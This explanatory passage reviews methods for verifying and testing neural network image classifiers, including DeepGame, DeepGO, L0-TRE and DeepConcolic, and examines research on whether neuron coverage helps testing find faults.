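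In explaining the A\* search, Wu and colleagues mistakenly state that all images at the same depth of the game tree, meaning after the same number of steps, are equally far from the original. Under L2, two steps on one pixel give a distance of 2τ, while one step on each of two pixels gives √2τ, or about 1.41τ. Three steps on three different pixels give about 1.73τ, so an image deeper in the tree can be closer to x. A lower bound based on depth could therefore be too high. The bound remains valid if the search compares actual distances.

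### How tight are the bounds?

For one MNIST digit, Wu and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.012 and an upper bound of 2.84 on the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example. The upper bound is about the distance produced by turning eight pixels from black to white. The lower bound allows a change of about three grey levels in a single pixel. Changing all 784 pixels by one grey level produces a distance nine times larger than the lower bound. The true distance could lie anywhere between the two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 200.

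Even the figure of 0.012 covers only grid images. A\* computes a lower bound on FMSR, and a bound for all images must be ½d(k, τ) smaller. With the illustrative error of 0.45, that bound would be negative. It would be positive only if τ were below 0.00086, less than a quarter of a grey level. Wu and colleagues report neither τ nor the Lipschitz constants for these experiments, so the published bound does not establish that every image within 0.012 is safe.

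Wu and colleagues ran the competitive game on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship. Each round of Monte Carlo tree search improved the upper bounds for all features, while Alpha-Beta Pruning worked through the features one at a time. The upper bound fell and the lower bound rose, as intended. But the gap between them widened when more features could change, because each added feature gives the players more moves at every turn.

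One round of Monte Carlo tree search typically takes minutes. A round of A\* also takes minutes at first but can take hours once the tree has grown. The lower bound, which is harder to obtain, therefore improves more slowly than the upper bound.

### DeepGame as an attack

In a comparison of six tools that search for adversarial examples under the L0 norm, DeepGame changed the fewest pixels on MNIST, about six on average, against seven for CW and between 11 and 34 for L0-TRE, DLV, SafeCV and JSMA. On CIFAR-10 it came second with 2.9 pixels, behind L0-TRE, a related tool from the same group, with 2.6.

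The distances DeepGame found in this comparison are not guaranteed to be minimal. For speed, Wu and colleagues used an inadmissible version of A\*, whose estimate of the remaining distance can be too high, so the search may miss the nearest adversarial example and return a more distant one. They also set τ to 1, the full range of a pixel. The results are valid upper bounds and show that DeepGame is a good attack, but they provide no evidence about its lower bounds.

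The group's most practical test was on a network that recognises traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. The network had won a public challenge run by the company Nexar, with an accuracy above 90%. Each image has 112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 colour values. In tests on 1,000 images, Wicker and colleagues changed the classification by altering an average of 4.85 values, and the search took 0.3 seconds per image. They then took the 500 images that the network did not classify as green and made it classify all of them as green. This took an average of 3.23 changed values, slightly more than the three in a single pixel.

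These counterexamples need no Lipschitz constant, and finding them quickly does not mean a proof of safety would be quick. Wicker and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found a safe network.

### What limits the guarantee

The computation needed for a full search grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that may change. If only four pixels can vary, τ can be 0.45 with the illustrative figures, and a few hundred grid images are enough. If all 784 pixels can vary, the search needs about 10¹¹⁸⁰. Wicker and colleagues had estimated that the game has roughly 1000²⁰ states for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet photographs.

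The method also needs a valid Lipschitz constant. If the value is too small, the search can miss a class change between grid points. A value larger than necessary is safe but slows the search. Doubling the constants halves τ, which multiplies the number of grid images by about 10²³⁶ when all 784 pixels may change.

Wu and colleagues describe DeepGame as an anytime method. A user can stop it at any moment and still have both bounds, which only improve with more time. It also needs little access to the network, since it mostly runs the network on chosen images. Adding layers or neurons makes each run slower but does not enlarge the grid unless it also raises the Lipschitz constants. These properties help in finding upper bounds on large networks, but they help less with lower bounds, because a valid lower bound can still be too small to be useful. Bound-propagation verifiers need all the weights,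 but they can prove that a region is safe even when every pixel varies at once.

### DeepGO, L0-TRE and video

DeepGO, which Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska introduced in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), computes the lowest and highest score a class can reach when some of the inputs vary. Suppose one pixel varies from 0 to 1, the score is 0.8 at 0 and 0.6 at 1, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The score cannot fall below 0.2, and it could be that low only when the pixel is 0.6, so DeepGO runs the network there. If the score there is 0.7, the lower bound rises to 0.45. DeepGO repeats this until the lower bound is close to the lowest score it has seen. For several pixels it nests the searches, so the amount of computation depends on how many pixels vary rather than on the number of neurons. In one test, eight pixels of a 14-by-14 digit could take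 any value, and DeepGO found that the network's confidence in the class 0 stayed above 74%. On six small networks with two inputs each, it averaged about five seconds on a laptop, while Reluplex timed out on four of them. However, Ruan and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the slopes between points already sampled by a safety factor. The estimate becomes large enough in the limit of infinitely many samples, but after finitely many it may miss a steeper stretch, which can make the lower bound wrong. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) estimates the constant the same way.

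L0-TRE measures distance by the number of pixels changed. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) used it to test every set of t pixels over a grid of values, starting with t = 1, and averaged the resulting bounds over a test set. Graphics processors handle many images at once. For 5,300 small MNIST images, testing single pixels took less than 0.1 seconds per image and gave an estimated average radius of 1.97 pixels, close to the final 2.1. Larger sets require much more computation, since a full-size MNIST image has 784 single pixels but about 80 million sets of three. With more than two classes, the lower bound can also miss adversarial examples, because L0-TRE checks for misclassification only at the change that lowers the right class's confidence most. Another change may lower that confidence less but raise a single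 rival above it.

Wu and Kwiatkowska (*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, 2019) extended the game to networks that classify video. One player picks an optical flow, which records how each pixel moves between two consecutive frames, and the other changes values within it. For a video of a hammer throw, the upper bound was 5,670.31 after 20 iterations and the lower bound was 52.95 after 1,000, both measured as L2 distances between flows. Wu and Kwiatkowska write that the lower bound covers all possible inputs within that distance, "not just a discrete subset". Their theorem contradicts this, because it subtracts half the grid width to get from grid points to all inputs. They also derive their condition on τ from distances between videos, but the grid is in the space of flows, and they leave the relation between the two open.

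## How does DeepConcolic generate tests, and what does high coverage show?

DeepConcolic generates inputs that put a network's neurons into states the existing tests have not reached, then checks whether the network misclassifies any of these inputs. High coverage shows that the tests have exercised many of the network's neurons. Researchers dispute whether this makes the tests better at finding faults, and most studies suggest it does not. Even full coverage proves nothing about inputs outside the test suite.

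### Concolic testing in ordinary software

The word "concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". Concrete testing runs a program on actual values, which is fast but can miss rare behaviour. If a program crashes only when y = 2x + 7, random 32-bit values of x and y will trigger the crash about once in four billion runs. Symbolic execution treats x and y as unknowns and uses a constraint solver to find values that satisfy the conditions along each path through the program. It can find the crash directly, but large programs have too many paths to try them all.

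A concolic tool alternates between concrete execution and symbolic analysis. For example, it might run the program on x = 1 and y = 1 and record that a branch condition was false. It then uses a solver to find values that make the condition true, such as x = 1 and y = 9, and runs the program on them. Each run reveals branches that the tool could test next.

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to neural networks. A ReLU is treated as a branch because it is either active (it passes its sum on) or inactive (it outputs zero). A path is then an activation pattern, which lists the state of every ReLU for a given input. A network with 10,000 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so a coverage criterion has to select a manageable set of behaviours to test.

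### Coverage criteria

DeepConcolic takes a criterion as a list of requirements, each written as a formula about neuron values. Coverage is the share of requirements that the test suite meets.

Neuron coverage requires, for each hidden neuron, a test x that makes the neuron's sum u(x) at least zero. Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced the criterion in *DeepXplore* (2017), where a neuron counts as covered only if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage resembles statement coverage in software, which requires the tests to run every line of code.

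Sign-sign coverage, from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by Sun, Huang and Kroening, is more demanding. It adapts MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), which the avionics standard DO-178C requires for critical software. Take the decision

((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

MC/DC requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own. For example, if a is 1 and c is 5, changing b from 1 to 0 turns the outcome from false to true. Four tests are enough for all three conditions.

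Each neuron in a network acts as a decision, and the neurons in the previous layer act as its conditions. For every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, sign-sign coverage requires two inputs. Changing from one input to the other must switch the state of both neurons but of no other neuron in the earlier layer.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy network whose first layer computes 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and x₂ − x₁. The input (0.1, 0) gives sums of 0.4, 0 and −0.1, and (0, −1) gives −1, 2 and −1. A sum of zero counts as active, so only the first neuron switches state. The first neuron of the next layer, with weights 2, −7 and 1, drops from 0.8 to −14 and also switches, so the two inputs cover the pair. But the first-layer neuron's switch lowers that sum by only 0.8, which alone would leave it at zero and the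 next-layer neuron active. The other 14 comes from the second neuron, whose output rose from 0 to 2 without a change of state. Covering a pair therefore does not show that one neuron's switch caused the other's.

Neuron boundary coverage requires two tests for each neuron, one that pushes the sum above an upper bound and another that pushes it below a lower bound. These bounds are usually the highest and lowest values the neuron reached on the training data, as *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains. Related criteria divide the range between the bounds into k sections and require a test in each, or count the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer.

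Lipschitz coverage concerns the network's outputs. Given a candidate constant c and a set of small input regions, it requires two inputs in each region such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ > c · ‖x − x′‖

Such a pair proves that c is too small to be a Lipschitz constant for that region. Full coverage is usually impossible because c may be a valid constant for some regions.

### Generating one test

DeepConcolic can start from a single seed input. It then works as follows:

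1. It removes every requirement that the current tests already meet.
2. It runs the tests and picks the unmet requirement that one of them comes closest to meeting. For neuron coverage, this is the inactive neuron with the highest sum, after a correction for the typical size of values in each layer.
3. It solves for a new input that meets the requirement and is as close as possible to that test.
4. It keeps the new input only if it lies within a set distance of an input whose class is known, such as a training image. If not, it tries again until it has used up its budget for that requirement.
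5. Once the suite is complete, it compares the class of each test with that of the nearest known input. If the two differ, the test counts as an adversarial example.

Suppose a first-layer neuron computes x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.3. For the seed (0.5, 0.2) the sum is −0.2, so the neuron is inactive. Under L∞, both inputs may change by up to d. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by d adds 3d to the sum, so the neuron becomes active when d reaches 0.2/3, or about 0.067. The new test is about (0.567, 0.133). Under L0, changing one input is enough, for example lowering x₂ to 0.1.

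In deeper layers, the sum also depends on which earlier ReLUs are active. DeepConcolic fixes them all in the state they have for the existing test. Each ReLU then either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero, so every later sum is a linear function of the inputs. In the toy network, the input (0, 1) leaves the first and third neurons active and the second inactive. A next-layer neuron with weights 3, 6 and −5 then computes

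3(4x₁ + x₂) − 5(x₂ − x₁) = 17x₁ − 2x₂

which holds as long as 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₂ > 0 and x₂ ≥ x₁. At (0, 1) the sum is −2. Finding the nearest input that makes it zero is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. The answer is about (0.105, 0.895), at an L∞ distance of 0.105.

This works for L∞ because limits on each entry's change are linear inequalities. L2 distances are not linear. For L0, the tool uses the optimisation method from L0-TRE. Because the linear program fixes the earlier ReLUs, an input with a different activation pattern might still activate the neuron even if the program has no solution. A failed attempt therefore does not prove that the requirement is impossible.

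### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore, a tool that looks for inputs on which several networks disagree while also increasing neuron coverage. DeepXplore changes images by altering the lighting, covering part of the image or blacking out small patches. Both tools started from one random image.

| Tool and setting | Neuron coverage on MNIST | Neuron coverage on CIFAR-10 |
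|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L∞ | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic reached higher coverage in every case, but its lead on CIFAR-10 under L∞ was less than two percentage points. Huang gives slightly different figures in lecture slides also titled *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, with 89.59% for DeepConcolic under L∞ and 89.5% for DeepXplore's blackout mode. DeepXplore was much faster, finishing in seconds, while the DeepConcolic experiments had a 12-hour time limit on a 24-core machine.

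The next table gives the share of adversarial examples under each criterion. Tests could differ from a known image by up to 0.3 under L∞ or 100 pixels under L0.

| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | excluded | excluded |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

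Some of these adversarial examples were as close as possible to the original, with a change of one grey level (1/255) under L∞ or a single pixel under L0. Using a more demanding criterion did not reliably produce more adversarial examples. On MNIST under L∞, the share of adversarial examples was about 700 times higher with neuron coverage than with sign-sign coverage, while on CIFAR-10 boundary coverage produced the highest share. The comparison is rough, because testing started from one image for neuron coverage and from 1,000 for the other two criteria. Sun and colleagues also tested only a subset of neurons for those two, and left out sign-sign coverage under L0 because the optimisation took too much computation.

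The Lipschitz coverage experiments used constants from 0.01 to 20 on 50 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images. Among a million random pairs of inputs around the first MNIST image, the highest ratio of output change to input change was 3.23. DeepConcolic found a pair with a ratio of 10.38, so any valid Lipschitz constant for that region must be at least 10.38. Such a test can show that an estimated constant is too small, but it cannot supply the valid constant that DeepGame needs.

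### Later versions at Liverpool

Huang led the tool's further development at Liverpool, with support from the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with more criteria and ways of generating tests, including gradient-based search and fuzzing (random changes to valid inputs). The same software collection contains TestRNN for recurrent networks, EKiML for data poisoning in random forests, and GUAP, which looks for a single alteration that fools an image classifier on a whole set of images.

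In the tutorial's sample runs, the time needed varied greatly with the coverage criterion. On a network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, 100 iterations of the L0 search raised neuron coverage from 36.5% to 56.9% in under a minute and produced 92 tests, four of them adversarial. Ten iterations for sign-sign coverage with linear programming took up to 15 minutes and reached 0.0034%. The linear programs typically had more than 100,000 constraints. At that rate, full coverage could take about 300 days, if it is possible at all. A gradient-based version reached 1.37% in about 12 minutes, but only by relaxing the criterion to let more than one neuron in the earlier layer change sign.

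The new version also has an optional filter that rejects implausible tests, meaning inputs that are outliers compared with the training data. For images, closeness to a known picture may be enough to make a test plausible, but a record of smartphone sensor readings can be close to a real one and still combine values that never occur together.

In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) replaced neurons with what they call hidden features, because a single neuron often has no clear meaning. They used standard statistical methods to summarise each layer's values as a few weighted combinations, and divided the range of each combination into intervals. A Bayesian network records how often the tests reach each interval, and how intervals in one layer depend on those in the layer before. The Bayesian network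 is a table of probabilities, unrelated to the Bayesian neural networks that Kwiatkowska's group studied. Feature coverage is the share of intervals that the tests reach often enough.

In 360 runs on a small MNIST network, between 10% and 60% of iterations produced a new test. Coverage rose in jumps and often stalled, partly because the solver uses an approximation of the network and its solutions often miss the target interval. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues acknowledge that some searches may never increase coverage.

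### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Coverage-guided testing assumes that tests which exercise more of a network are more likely to reveal its errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) challenged this assumption in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, presented at the ICSE software-engineering conference in the same session as the DeepConcolic team's tool demonstration. Li and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural images are sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial examples would therefore find some whether or not its coverage is high.

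The argument applies less directly to DeepConcolic, which does not aim for misclassification when generating tests. But Sun and colleagues compared their method with random testing only for Lipschitz coverage. For the other three criteria, they did not report how many adversarial examples random changes of the same size would have found, so their results can't show that coverage helped.

The most extensive test came from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard attacks, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), and added a term that rewards more even activity across neurons, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the term's weight and other settings, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. They measured how coverage correlated with the attack's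 success rate for each of 64 combinations of network, attack and activity threshold.

Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. The attack's average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest weight. Part of that fall is unsurprising, because the attack was optimized for two goals at once. Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural and predictions less varied. In one MNIST experiment, the digits started out evenly distributed, but the network classified 45% of the altered images as 8, a class that already activates many neurons.

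Other studies reached similar conclusions. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided tool. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, the networks did not improve in line with coverage, and the tool was less effective than PGD. Jasmine Sekhon and Cody Fleming, in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), still found corner-case behaviour after reaching 100% neuron coverage. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) makes the more basic objection that a test set may reach high coverage because it shares the training set's biases, and that both sets may lack features that matter in actual use.

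Coverage figures also depend heavily on when a neuron counts as active. For unaltered test images, Harel-Canada and colleagues measured average neuron coverage of 85.6% with a threshold of zero and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1 within each layer. In the Liverpool tutorial, one random input appeared to cover 99.4% of a network for sensor data because the tool used the values after the ReLUs, which are never negative, and so counted every hidden neuron as active.

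Sun, Huang and colleagues, who support structural coverage, acknowledge that a few training inputs can reach 100% neuron coverage. They offer sign-sign coverage and its variants as a compromise between criteria that are too weak and ones that are impossible to satisfy. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only neuron coverage, so their results do not settle whether the stricter criteria work better. They also "do not claim that NC is useless", and warn mainly against making it the goal of test generation. Earlier research found a similar problem in ordinary software, where code coverage is not strongly correlated with how well tests find faults, yet safety standards still require it. But a line of code that no test has run is an obvious gap in testing, whereas an inactive neuron may not correspond to any behaviour an engineer would want to check.

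In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) review 89 papers and still list the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. They also call for standardised evaluation, because existing studies use different networks, data and measures of success.
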